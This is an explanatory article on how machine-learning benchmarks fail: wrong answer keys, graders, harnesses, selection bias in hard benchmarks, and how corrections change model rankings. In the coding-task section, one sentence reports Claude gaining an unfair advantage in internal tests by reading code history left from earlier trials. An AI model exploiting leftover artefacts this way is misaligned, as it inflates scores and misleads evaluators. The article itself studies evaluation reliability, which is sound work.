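# The reliability of machine-learning benchmarks and evaluation infrastructure

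## What is a benchmark made of, and what can go wrong with it?

A machine-learning benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Some benchmarks resemble school exams, such as GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 difficult science questions with four options each. Others resemble jobs, such as SWE-bench, in which a model receives a bug report from a real software project and has to fix the code. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers use them to choose between methods, and companies and governments use them to help make decisions about safety.

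A benchmark score depends on several parts, usually made by different people. An *item* is one question or task. The *answer key* holds the answers that the benchmark treats as correct. The model produces a response, and a *grader* decides whether it passes. The grader may be a string match, a set of software tests, a person, or another language model (a *judge model*). The *harness* is the software that gives items to the model, supplies its tools, and records and scores its responses. The *runtime environment* is the container (a sealed-off software workspace), hardware limits, files and network access that the model has while it works. Finally, someone combines the results into an aggregate score, and someone, often a different person, makes a claim based on it.

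### A multiple-choice question

An easy question in the GPQA format would be "Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere: (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) argon or (D) carbon dioxide?" This question is sound, but if it were changed to "Which of these gases do plants need?", it would have at least two defensible answers, and a model would have to guess which one the author had in mind. The answer key can also be wrong. The correct entry for the original question is B. If someone entered A by mistake, models that correctly answer nitrogen would lose a point and models that wrongly answer oxygen would gain one.

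The harness then turns the item into a prompt, and evaluators have a lot of freedom in how this is done. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, compares four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond and finds that each uses a different prompt template. Two tell the model to think step by step and two do not. The default temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choice, is 0 in one implementation, 0.5 in two and 1 in the fourth.

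A model can also fail a question it could have answered because of how it is hosted. Many evaluators run open models through hosting companies, and Epoch AI found that some hosts returned empty or cut-off responses. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B needs room for more than 32,000 tokens (word fragments) to take this test properly, and some hosts allow less. If the harness marks a truncated response wrong, it records a fault in the runtime environment as a gap in the model's knowledge of chemistry.

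The grader for a multiple-choice question is typically a regular expression, a pattern that extracts a letter from the response. A model that writes "nitrogen, the second option" has answered correctly but may still score zero because it didn't give the letter. A careless pattern can also extract a letter that wasn't meant as an answer. If it accepts the first stand-alone capital letter, it would record "A mixture that is mostly nitrogen" as answer A, oxygen.

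### A coding task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses software developers' own tests as both answer key and grader. Its items come from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues kept the pull requests that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after the human fix, and kept only the candidates in which at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 items. A model's patch succeeds if it applies cleanly and all the associated tests pass, including a median of 51 per item that check whether older functions still work.

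One of the items comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. The issue describes an extension that formats the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting is on. Jimenez and colleagues gave the issue to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained to resolve such issues, along with the full text of the files changed in the human fix. SWE-Llama edited the correct function but made it behave as if the setting were always on, so a test that runs with the setting off failed.

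That verdict was fair, but it depended on someone having written a test for the "off" case. Without that test, the same faulty patch could have passed. A correct patch could also have failed if a test had required exact wording that wasn't in the issue. Jimenez and colleagues caution that passing tests is not enough to guarantee reliable code, since models' patches are often less thorough or readable than human ones.

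The harness matters more here than it does for a multiple-choice question. When Jimenez and colleagues used a simple search tool to choose which files to show Claude 2, the model resolved 1.96% of the items. When they showed it the files that the human fix had edited, it resolved 4.8% of the same items. Newer models work as agents, which read files, run commands and revise their work over many steps, and this requires more software. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this software the agent harness, or scaffold, and notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. On SWE-bench Verified, a 500-item version meant to be more reliable, Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold makes a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

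The runtime environment can raise or lower a coding score. If the container has too little memory, many attempts fail together for reasons unrelated to the model's skill. Files left over from earlier attempts can raise the score. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage in some internal tests by examining the code history from previous trials. Sometimes an environment does not run at all. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems, so its percentages had a different denominator from scores on the full set.

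Even when every attempt is graded correctly, the benchmark score depends on how the results are combined. If an agent has a 75% chance of solving a task on each of three independent attempts, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once and about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. The higher figure matters to someone who can check the results and keep the best one, while someone running a customer service line probably cares about the lower one. A reader who isn't told how the score was calculated could easily take the two figures for results from different agents.

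### Reliability and construct validity

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the property it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where a construct is a quantity that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or extraversion. "Reasoning" and "coding ability" are also constructs.

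A test can be perfectly reliable and have no validity. If a test has twenty arithmetic problems, each with four options, and the correct answer is always in third place, a program that always prints "C" will score 20 out of 20 every time, on any machine, even though it cannot add. Shuffling the options would lower its score to about 5. Narrow coverage is a milder problem but harder to spot. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while covering too little of what it is supposed to measure. Twenty well-made addition problems, for example, make a poor test of "mathematics".

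*Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several kinds of evidence about construct validity, including content validity (whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of the property) and convergent and discriminant validity (whether scores correlate with scores on tests of similar things, and only with those). Comparing tests helps because each has its own quirks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) separates item-specific errors, such as a confusingly phrased question, from measurement errors, which come from temporary circumstances. Running the test again can average out some measurement errors, but it won't correct for a confusing question.

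*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats validity as a property of the inference someone draws from a score, rather than of the benchmark itself. It writes the inference as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measured performance M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, supports a conclusion I. More ambitious conclusions need more assumptions. Concluding that a model resolved 60% of these items under this harness requires very few, while concluding that it can replace a junior programmer requires a great many, including that the items resemble a junior programmer's work and that the tests catch what a colleague would catch. Because the same score can be good evidence for the first conclusion and poor evidence for the second, assessing each inference seems more useful than giving a general verdict on the benchmark.

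### Two senses of robustness

*Model robustness* is how well a model maintains its performance when inputs are shifted, corrupted or chosen by an adversary. An image classifier that still recognises a dog in fog is robust in this sense. Many classifiers are not robust, and Freiesleben and Zezulka cite several studies in which small corruptions of the image sharply reduce accuracy. Such a drop is a weakness in the model, and the test that revealed it may be sound.

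A *measurement* is robust when its result stays the same under changes that should not matter, such as the wording of the instructions or the machine that runs the test. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, repeated runs of one implementation varied at least as much, so the prompt may not have mattered in this case. Rankings can be more sensitive. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025), a survey of benchmark problems, cites work in which small perturbations moved models up or down eight places on MMLU, a widely quoted multiple-choice exam.

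Whether a result is measurement noise or a weakness in the model depends on what the benchmark is for. Suppose that reordering the answer options lowers a model's score by ten points. A chemist who wants to measure the model's knowledge of chemistry will regard the drop as noise, but a hospital that plans to have the model choose from a list of diagnoses should regard it as a weakness in the model.

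### Training data, test data and the rise of shared test sets

A model that has memorised its exercises will do well on those exercises and perhaps on nothing else. Machine-learning researchers therefore split their data. They fit the model on a *training set* and measure it on a *test set* that it has not seen. The measured quantity is the average error on the test set:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

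Here xᵢ is an item, yᵢ is the answer in the key, f(xᵢ) is the model's response, and ℓ is the grader's verdict, in the simplest case 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. Researchers want to know the expected error, the average over all the items they might have drawn. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for estimating it from the average error on the test items: the test data must be independent of the model, the items must be independent draws from a single population, and there must be enough of them.

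Independence is easily broken, even by a researcher who never trains on a test item, because trying many models and keeping whichever scores best on the test set is enough to break it. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) quotes a 1973 textbook that described this as "training on the testing data", and a later one that recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end. People who test language models face the same problem when they adjust prompts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide for outside evaluators, suggests as a starting point tuning on 70–80% of the items and reporting results only on the 20–30% held back.

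Shared test sets became central to the field partly because funders wanted proof of progress. In the mid-1980s, when money for artificial intelligence was scarce after repeated unmet promises, Charles Wayne of the US defence research agency DARPA had a standards institute prepare common speech datasets and judged research teams by their results on them. One of these, TIMIT, was released on CD-ROM in 1988 with a fixed training/test split. A public archive at the University of California, Irvine, spread the use of shared datasets from 1987, and the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits followed in 1998. With ImageNet, results on a shared test set came to determine which methods succeeded. Its yearly competition, held from 2010 to 2017, required programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, including more than 100 dog breeds. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals by about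 ten percentage points, and the field turned to deep learning. Reported error in the competition fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015.

Researchers tested models on the same ImageNet images for years, which by the textbook account should have made the scores worthless. In 2019, Recht and colleagues checked by collecting new images with the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11–14%, which Barocas and colleagues equate to about five years of progress, but the ranking of the models held. The most likely cause of the drop was some subtle difference between the old and new images, because the newer models, which had had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test set, lost the least. ImageNet therefore supported claims about which model was better much more firmly than claims about how accurate any of them was. It is less clear whether the same holds for language models, because they train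 on text from much of the internet, which may include the test.

### How a fault travels upward

Every term in the formula for average error depends on an entry in the answer key and a verdict from the grader, but the average doesn't show which terms were sound. Suppose 5 of the 100 answers in a key are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly scores 95. A model that gets five questions wrong would also score 95 with a flawless key, so the score alone doesn't show whether the errors are in the model's answers or in the key. Repeating the test would narrow the error bars without correcting the score.

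Errors in a benchmark can spread to work that builds on it. SWE-bench has a 300-item "Lite" subset that reuses its items and tests, and *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes a growing family of successors, including versions for Java and for issues that contain images. Any successor built the same way as the original may share its weaknesses. Errors also affect composite measures. The index described in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* combines 59 benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, into a single figure for each of 264 models. One wrong letter in the GPQA-Diamond answer key shifts a model's score on that benchmark by about half a percentage point, and the index by far less. Combining benchmarks therefore limits the effect of any single error but makes it harder to find, because someone who doubted the index would have to work back through the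 benchmark scores, harness settings and graders' verdicts to the question with the wrong key.

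## How common are wrong answer keys, and how are they found?

Researchers have found errors in most of the answer keys they have examined, often in a few percent of the items. Thorough checks are rare because they are slow and expensive. MMLU, for example, has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from chemistry to philosophy, and each subject needs a reviewer who knows it. Researchers therefore often use models to pick out suspicious items and ask people to review only those. This saves time and money but undercounts errors, because reviewers never see the ones that the models miss.

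### Wrong keys, ambiguous questions and grading faults

Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. In a post about finding flawed benchmark questions, Stanford AI Lab distinguishes between incorrect answer keys, ambiguous questions and grading issues.

A key may be wrong from the start. For some MMLU questions, the original source gives B as the answer but MMLU lists C. A key can also go out of date. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic language models, describes an exam question whose key gives the number of NATO members as 15. The alliance now has 32, and last had 15 in 1982.

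An ambiguous question has to be rewritten or removed, because no answer key for it would be correct. *Jais 3* also mentions a question about Arab culture with three equally plausible options, only one of which earns a point.

Grading faults, such as Stanford AI Lab's example of a grader that accepts "4" but not "$4.00", are harder to find. Reviewers have to read the models' responses as well as the questions and the key, which takes longer.

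Many published error rates combine several of these faults. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues reviewed 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of the benchmark's questions contain an error. That figure includes unclear questions and questions with several correct options, as well as wrong keys. Error rates varied widely by subject. In virology, 57% of the reviewed questions had an error, so a model's score was a poor guide to its knowledge of the subject.

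### Confident learning

Confident learning compares each label in a dataset with the probabilities a trained classifier gives to all possible labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used it to search ten popular image, text and audio datasets for label errors.

The classifier must not have trained on the label it is checking, or it might repeat that label. For most of the datasets, Northcutt and colleagues divided the items into parts, trained on all but one part, and predicted the labels of the remaining part. They repeated this until every item had a prediction.

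Suppose an image has the label "white stork", but the classifier gives "black stork" a high probability. The method sets a separate threshold for each class, because classifiers are more confident about some classes than others. A class's threshold is the average probability that the classifier gives it across all the images with that label. If the stork image passes the threshold for "black stork", and no other class that passes its own threshold has a higher probability, the method counts the image as a likely black stork mislabeled as a white stork.

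Counting every such pair gives a table Q, with a row for each given label and a column for each likely true label. After scaling, the entry Q(i, j) estimates the share of all items that have label i but belong to class j. The diagonal of the table holds the items with correct labels, so the estimated share of errors is

ρ = 1 − Σ Q(i, i)

In a dataset of n items, the method flags ρ × n, starting with those where the probability of the given label is furthest below that of the most probable alternative.

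The calculation assumes that the chance of a mix-up depends only on the true class. A tiger may be more likely to be mislabelled "cheetah" than "CD player", but every photograph of a tiger is assumed to be equally likely to be mislabelled "cheetah". Real images are less uniform, and unusual views cause false alarms. For example, confident learning flagged a correctly labelled close-up of part of an antique sewing machine and a correctly labelled view of a runway from inside an aeroplane.

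People therefore have to check the flags. Northcutt and colleagues showed flagged items to five crowd workers each, checking every flagged item in most datasets and a sample in two very large ones. The workers could choose the given label, the classifier's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted a flag as an error if fewer than three of the five workers chose the given label.

On average across the ten datasets, 51% of the flags were real errors. The share ranged from 54 of 275 flags in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to 275 of 307 in AudioSet, a set of sound clips. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels in an average dataset were wrong. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had the lowest rate at 0.15%, and QuickDraw, a set of sketches, had the highest at about 10%.

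The workers confirmed 2,916 errors in ImageNet, or about 6% of the images. They agreed on a replacement label for fewer than half of these (1,428). They decided that both labels applied to 597 images and that neither applied to 293, and they reached no majority on the remaining 598.

Northcutt and colleagues then looked at how the errors affected the ranking of 34 ImageNet classifiers. Removing the errors from the test left the ranking largely unchanged. But when they scored the classifiers only on images with a wrong label and an agreed correction, a large network called NASNet ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that the larger networks had learned the patterns in the annotators' mistakes and were reproducing them. This also makes errors harder to find with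 a model, since a model that reproduces a mistake will agree with the wrong label.

### Item statistics

Confident learning suits datasets in which many items share the same few labels. In a multiple-choice exam, "B" means something different in every question, so a table of how often B is mistaken for C would be useless. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses methods from educational testing, which need only a table of which models answered which items correctly.

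Their starting point is that people usually report a benchmark result as a single average. This makes sense if a model's total score contains all the information that the test provides about its ability. Truong and colleagues show that, if so, a single underlying ability must account for the results, and the chance that model i answers item j correctly must follow a formula called the Rasch model:

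P(xᵢⱼ = 1) = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ)

Here xᵢⱼ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, θᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the item's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A model with more ability is more likely to answer each item correctly. Models that pass one item should therefore tend to pass the others, and no two items should be negatively correlated across models.

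Truong and colleagues calculate three statistics for each item, and treat a low or negative value as a sign of trouble:

- The item-total correlation compares the models' results on the item with their total scores.
- The average tetrachoric correlation compares the item with each of the other items. It treats a pass as a sign that some hidden, continuous quantity has crossed a cut-off, and estimates how closely the hidden quantities behind two items move together.
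- The scalability coefficient adds up the item's covariances with all the other items and compares the sum with the variation that chance would produce.

Suppose five models score 90, 85, 80, 60 and 55 on a test, and only the two weakest pass one item. The item-total correlation is about −0.97, whereas the Rasch model predicts a positive correlation. A wrong key could easily cause this. The three strong models might have chosen the correct answer, while the two weak ones made a mistake that happened to match the key.

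A flagged item may also have a correct answer key. If the item is a word problem in Thai and the rest of the test is in English, the two weak models may be the ones that can read Thai. Truong and colleagues show that items can have negative correlations when they draw on different enough skills, so an expert still has to look at each flagged item. To save the expert time, the researchers have a language model review the item first and write a short justification, which the expert then checks.

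Experts confirmed evident flaws in up to 84% of the questions the method flagged across nine benchmarks. That was the highest rate for any one benchmark, so more of the flags were false alarms on the others.

Even a small share of flawed questions can change how models rank. Truong and colleagues cite work by Vendrow and colleagues on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, which found that about 5% of the questions were invalid. When the benchmark was revised, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, rose from third-lowest to second among the models compared. Such changes are possible when most models answer nearly all the sound questions correctly, because the flawed questions then account for many of the remaining differences in score.

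Truong and colleagues also tested their statistics on GSM8K, because Vendrow and colleagues had already marked its invalid questions. Of the 997 questions in the test, 88 (nearly 9%) were marked invalid. For the same amount of reviewing, the statistics found more of these 88 than two simpler measures of disagreement among models did. However, the rate of discovery fell quickly as reviewers moved down the list, and no single method found every invalid question.

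None of the three statistics can detect a wrong answer key on an item that every model passes or every model fails, because a correlation requires some variation. This matters more as models improve and more items fall into these two groups.

### Agreement among models against the key

If every model gives the same answer to an item and the key has a different one, the key may be wrong.

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested this idea on MMLU in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 items to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 items, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The expert review by Gema and colleagues had already accounted for 34 of these disputes. Yue and Vance examined the other 35, concluded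 that the key was wrong in 29, and left six unresolved.

The key was therefore wrong in all 63 resolved cases. The models' shared answer was right in 61. One of the two remaining questions had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose an option that matched neither the key nor the models' answer.

One of the disputed questions asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is the standard textbook answer. The purchase raises consumption and lowers net exports by the same amount, so GDP, which counts only domestic production, does not change.

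The result is strong evidence about these 69 questions, but agreement among twelve models is much weaker evidence than agreement among twelve independent experts would be. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks from three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Adding more leading models to the panel may therefore add less evidence than it seems to.

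In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models answered 198 GPQA questions, and on six of them all four agreed on an answer that the grader rejected. Two of these rejections were grading faults. In one, the models gave the correct pH values for a titration in a sentence, while the key listed them separated by a semicolon. On another question, the models calculated an energy of 1,900 kJ/mol and the key had 11.44 kJ/g, which is the same quantity per gram instead of per mole. *LLMs as a Jury* attributes this mismatch to a convention that the models share, although the question may also be ambiguous if it doesn't specify the unit. All four models made a real mistake on a question about a chemical product, leaving out the same details of its three-dimensional structure.

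How far to trust agreement also depends on which models agree. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) used only three models, one of them the small gpt-5-nano, to check MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions about images. On 134 items, or 8.9%, every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, which differed from the key. The audit describes these items only as candidates for review. When two of its models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% when answers were randomly shuffled between questions. Some of the 134 items may therefore reflect shared model mistakes rather than wrong keys, so this evidence does not support reporting 8.9% as MMStar's error rate.

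Some checks don't depend on models. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) draws on official Taiwanese exams, which often reuse questions, so its developers could compare the keys given each time a question appeared. They found 31,312 groups of duplicates, and the keys agreed in 99.91% of them. Manual review showed that only two of the 27 apparent conflicts were real. Most of the others involved missing figures or differences in spacing and punctuation.

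Comparing the answer letters of repeated questions can produce false conflicts, because exams often change the order of the options. In another dataset, the developers found 322 apparent conflicts when they compared letters, but only one remained after they compared the text of the answers. Official exam keys seem to be much more consistent than many keys that researchers have assembled from the web. A consistent key can still be wrong, though, since an examiner can reuse a wrong answer along with the question.

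### Hard items and selection bias

Builders of difficult benchmarks often keep only the questions that current models appear to get wrong. This filter, known as a failure screen, selects hard questions, but it also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, because models that answer them correctly are marked wrong.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured how many errors such a screen collects, using the 50,000 ImageNet images on which researchers usually test classifiers. Two separate groups had since relabelled these images, and by the newer relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Guo ran 66 classifiers on the images and found 1,892 that all of them got wrong. Among those with a clear verdict from the relabelling, 61% had a wrong label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects, so a classifier could have correctly named a different one. Only 11% showed a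 single, correctly labelled object, which is the kind of image a builder of a hard benchmark wants.

Stricter screens have higher error rates. Each time Guo made the screen strict enough to halve the number of remaining images, the share with wrong labels rose by a factor of between 1.34 and 1.49, depending on whether the extra strictness came from more classifiers or from more attempts by the same one. The relationship is

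θ = πc / f

where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f is the share of images that pass through the screen, c is the share of wrongly labelled images that pass through, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the images that remain. The error rate rises whenever c is larger than f, meaning that the screen removes correctly labelled images faster than wrongly labelled ones.

The formula also gives the share of errors that the screen misses. For the 66 classifiers, π is 11.1%, f is 3.8% and θ is 61%, so c is about 21%. A reviewer who checked only the images that every classifier failed would find wrong labels on most of them, but would miss almost four-fifths of the wrong labels in ImageNet. Using 61% as the error rate for the whole benchmark would overestimate it more than fivefold.

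Published benchmarks show that this bias can be serious but is avoidable. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that one classifier could not identify in any of 324 zoomed crops. Its builders removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, yet Guo found that 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label. ImageNet-A also began with images that a classifier got wrong, but people then selected clear pictures of single objects. In a check by one annotator, its error rate was 10%, about the same as ImageNet's. The human selection probably removed many of the mislabeled images among those the classifier got wrong. Text benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, whose builders kept questions that leading models had failed, can have the same problem.

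Searches for errors in MMLU have a similar bias. The earlier expert review had corrected the keys to 85 of the questions that Yue and Vance used. All twelve models gave a different answer from the original key on only 34 of these, according to EconoTimes, so a search that flags only questions where every model differs from the key would have missed the other 51, or 60%. Such a search misses an error if even one model matches the wrong key, which can happen by chance, because the model makes the same mistake as the question's author, or because the key was in its training data.

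The 63 wrong keys in the disputed set are 1.2% of the 5,406 items. Adding the 29 newly discovered errors to the 85 that experts had already corrected gives 114 wrong keys, or 2.1%. This is a minimum, since neither search was certain to find every error. The 2.1% figure is lower than the 6.49% estimate partly because that estimate also includes ambiguous questions and other faults.

Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged items gives a better estimate of the overall rate. Northcutt and colleagues did this for ImageNet by having experts review 1,934 images, one flagged and one unflagged from each class where possible. The experts spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, compared with five seconds for the crowd workers, and found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Because 89% of all the images were unflagged, their errors added about 14 percentage points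 to the original estimate of 6%, raising it to around 20%.

This is still well above Guo's 11.1%, mainly, it seems, because the definitions differ. In more than half of the errors the experts found in unflagged images, the given label and another label both applied. Guo counts such labels as correct, and leaving them out of the experts' results lowers the estimate to roughly 9%. The older of the two relabellings Guo used gives 15.7%, so even careful reviewers of the same images can arrive at quite different rates.

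Reviewing every item avoids the selection problem, and language models have made this affordable. *Jais 3* used three judge models to audit 15 sets of Arabic benchmark questions and removed the 5.3% of items that all three flagged as flawed. The judges could still all miss the same error or reject the same sound question, so this rate depends on their accuracy.

The fault rate an audit finds can depend heavily on which questions it checks. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 medical benchmark questions, and all twelve missed 107 of them. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models gave the same alternative answer. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the key to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 (61%). It also faulted the keys for 60 of the 445 questions (13%) on which the four leading models disagreed. An audit limited to the questions that every model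 missed would have overlooked those 60.

The overlooked questions are also the ones that could affect a comparison. The 107 questions that every model missed lower all the scores equally, so errors in their keys can't change the order of the models. Errors in the keys of the 445 disputed questions could change it, because they take points from some models and give them to others, but the twelve models stayed in the same order when the study removed all 125 questions with doubtful keys.

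## When do wrong answer keys change the conclusion?

Correcting an answer key changes models' scores, but often not their ranking. Removing 125 doubtful medical questions barely changed the ranking of the twelve models in *From Small to Large*, but revising GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from near the bottom to second place.

### The arithmetic of flawed items

Suppose that a fraction r of a benchmark's items are flawed. A model has accuracy a on the sound items and a credit rate f on the flawed ones, meaning that the grader gives it a point on a share f of them, whether or not it deserves one. Its observed accuracy is

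A = (1 − r)a + rf

If model 1 is better than model 2 on the sound items, the difference between their observed scores is

A₁ − A₂ = (1 − r)(a₁ − a₂) + r(f₁ − f₂)

When both models have the same credit rate, the last term is zero. The better model stays ahead, and its lead shrinks slightly. The two models swap places only when

a₁ − a₂ < (f₂ − f₁) × r / (1 − r)

A benchmark of 1,000 items might have 60 flawed ones, so r is 0.06. The better model answers 95% of the sound items correctly and gets credit on 10% of the flawed ones, for a total of 893 + 6 = 899 points. The worse model answers 93% of the sound items correctly but gets credit on half the flawed ones, for about 874 + 30 = 904 points. The observed accuracies are 0.899 and 0.904, so the worse model appears better.

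Two models' credit rates on the flawed items can differ by at most 1, which limits how much those items can change the comparison. If 6% of items are flawed, they cannot overturn a lead of more than 6.4 points on the sound items. The limit is about 2 points if 2% are flawed and 72 points if 42% are, and almost no lead is larger than 72 points.

Differences as large as 10% against 50% need a particular cause. On a four-option question with a wrong key, a model that knows the answer gets no credit, while a model that picks one of the three wrong options at random matches the key a third of the time. Weaker models therefore gain a little from wrong keys. If a model is as accurate on these questions as on the others, and its mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, then f = (1 − a)/3 and the observed accuracy becomes

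A = (1 − 4r/3)a + r/3

On four-choice questions, if a model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, measured accuracy rises with true accuracy as long as fewer than three-quarters of the keys are wrong. With 6% of keys wrong, a true lead of 2 points shrinks to 1.84 points, and the order holds unless chance reverses it in a small sample. Otherwise, a worse model would have to match the key's specific mistakes to overtake a better one. It might do so because it trained on the benchmark or picked up the annotators' habits, as Northcutt and colleagues suspected of the large networks in their ImageNet test.

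### Scores near the ceiling

The same flawed items matter more as models improve, because models fail fewer of the sound ones. Suppose again that 6% of the items are flawed and that a model gets credit on a tenth of them. The flawed items then lower its score by 5.4 points, however able it is. If the model answers half of the sound items correctly, about 10% of its recorded failures are on flawed items. If it answers 95% of the sound items correctly, the share is 53%, and at 99% it is 85%. A researcher who went through the failures of the 99% model to find out what it cannot do would mostly be reading flawed items.

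Leads also get smaller as models improve. If each new model halves the previous one's error rate, accuracy on the sound items might go from 80% to 90%, 95% and 97.5%, with leads of 10, 5 and 2.5 points. In the example above, a 40-point difference in credit rates could overturn a lead of up to about 2.6 points, so it could overturn only the last of these three.

Once an answer key is less accurate than the models it is used to grade, a higher score may partly reflect models reproducing more of the key's mistakes. ImageNet showed signs of this by 2020. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) scored classifiers against both the original labels and a new, more careful set. Among the weaker half of the classifiers, the two scores rose together in a nearly straight line, but they were less closely related among the stronger ones. Several of the best classifiers matched the new labels more often than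 the original labels did.

### Benchmarks before and after correction

FrontierMath, run by Epoch AI, consists of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, it released a corrected version on June 12. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the new version addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

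All the models' scores rose and their rankings stayed similar, according to the website Digital Applied's (2026) report of Epoch AI's announcement. With 42% of the items flawed, the rankings could have changed completely, but the format of the problems probably prevented this. The answer to a FrontierMath problem is often a specific integer or formula, so a model has almost no chance of matching a wrong key by accident. If every model scored close to zero on the flawed problems, the errors lowered all the scores by roughly the same proportion. If no model could pass a flawed problem, for example, a model that could solve 80% of the problems would have scored only 46%.

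Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had experts check each question and answer, with help from models. They accepted 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain because nobody could determine whether they were valid. They then tested models on the old and new versions, averaging five attempts per question. The table shows accuracy in percent on the full set and on the items whose question or answer changed.

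| Model | Full set, original | Full set, revised | Changed items, original | Changed items, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

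Zhai and colleagues report an average gain of 7 to 10 points on the full set. The revision separated two models that had tied, but no model overtook another. Several gaps narrowed, with DeepSeek V3.2's deficit to Qwen3-Max falling from 5.1 points to 1.8. On the changed items alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first.

The third column of scores is the credit rate f from the formula, and it ranges from about 8% to 20%. The formula also gives a rough estimate of r. Unchanged items add nothing to the gain, so dividing a model's gain on the full set by its gain on the changed items gives the share of items that changed, which is 26% for five of the seven models. GPT-5.2 still finished behind Gemini 3 Pro on the full set because it trailed by about 8 points on the unchanged items, which make up about three-quarters of the set.

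All seven models did better on the revised items than on the full set. This fits Guo's finding about failure screens, since many of these questions had probably seemed hard only because their keys were wrong. But part of the difference may arise because models proposed some of the repairs and checked others. Although experts made the final decisions, this could have biased the new key towards the answers that models tend to give.

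The corrections also changed the conclusion about overconfidence. Zhai and colleagues asked each model how confident it was in its answers and measured how far that confidence was from its actual accuracy. On the changed items, this calibration error fell from 63 to 28 for GPT-5.2 and from 70 to 28 for DeepSeek V3.2. Much of the apparent overconfidence was confidence in answers that the old key had wrongly rejected.

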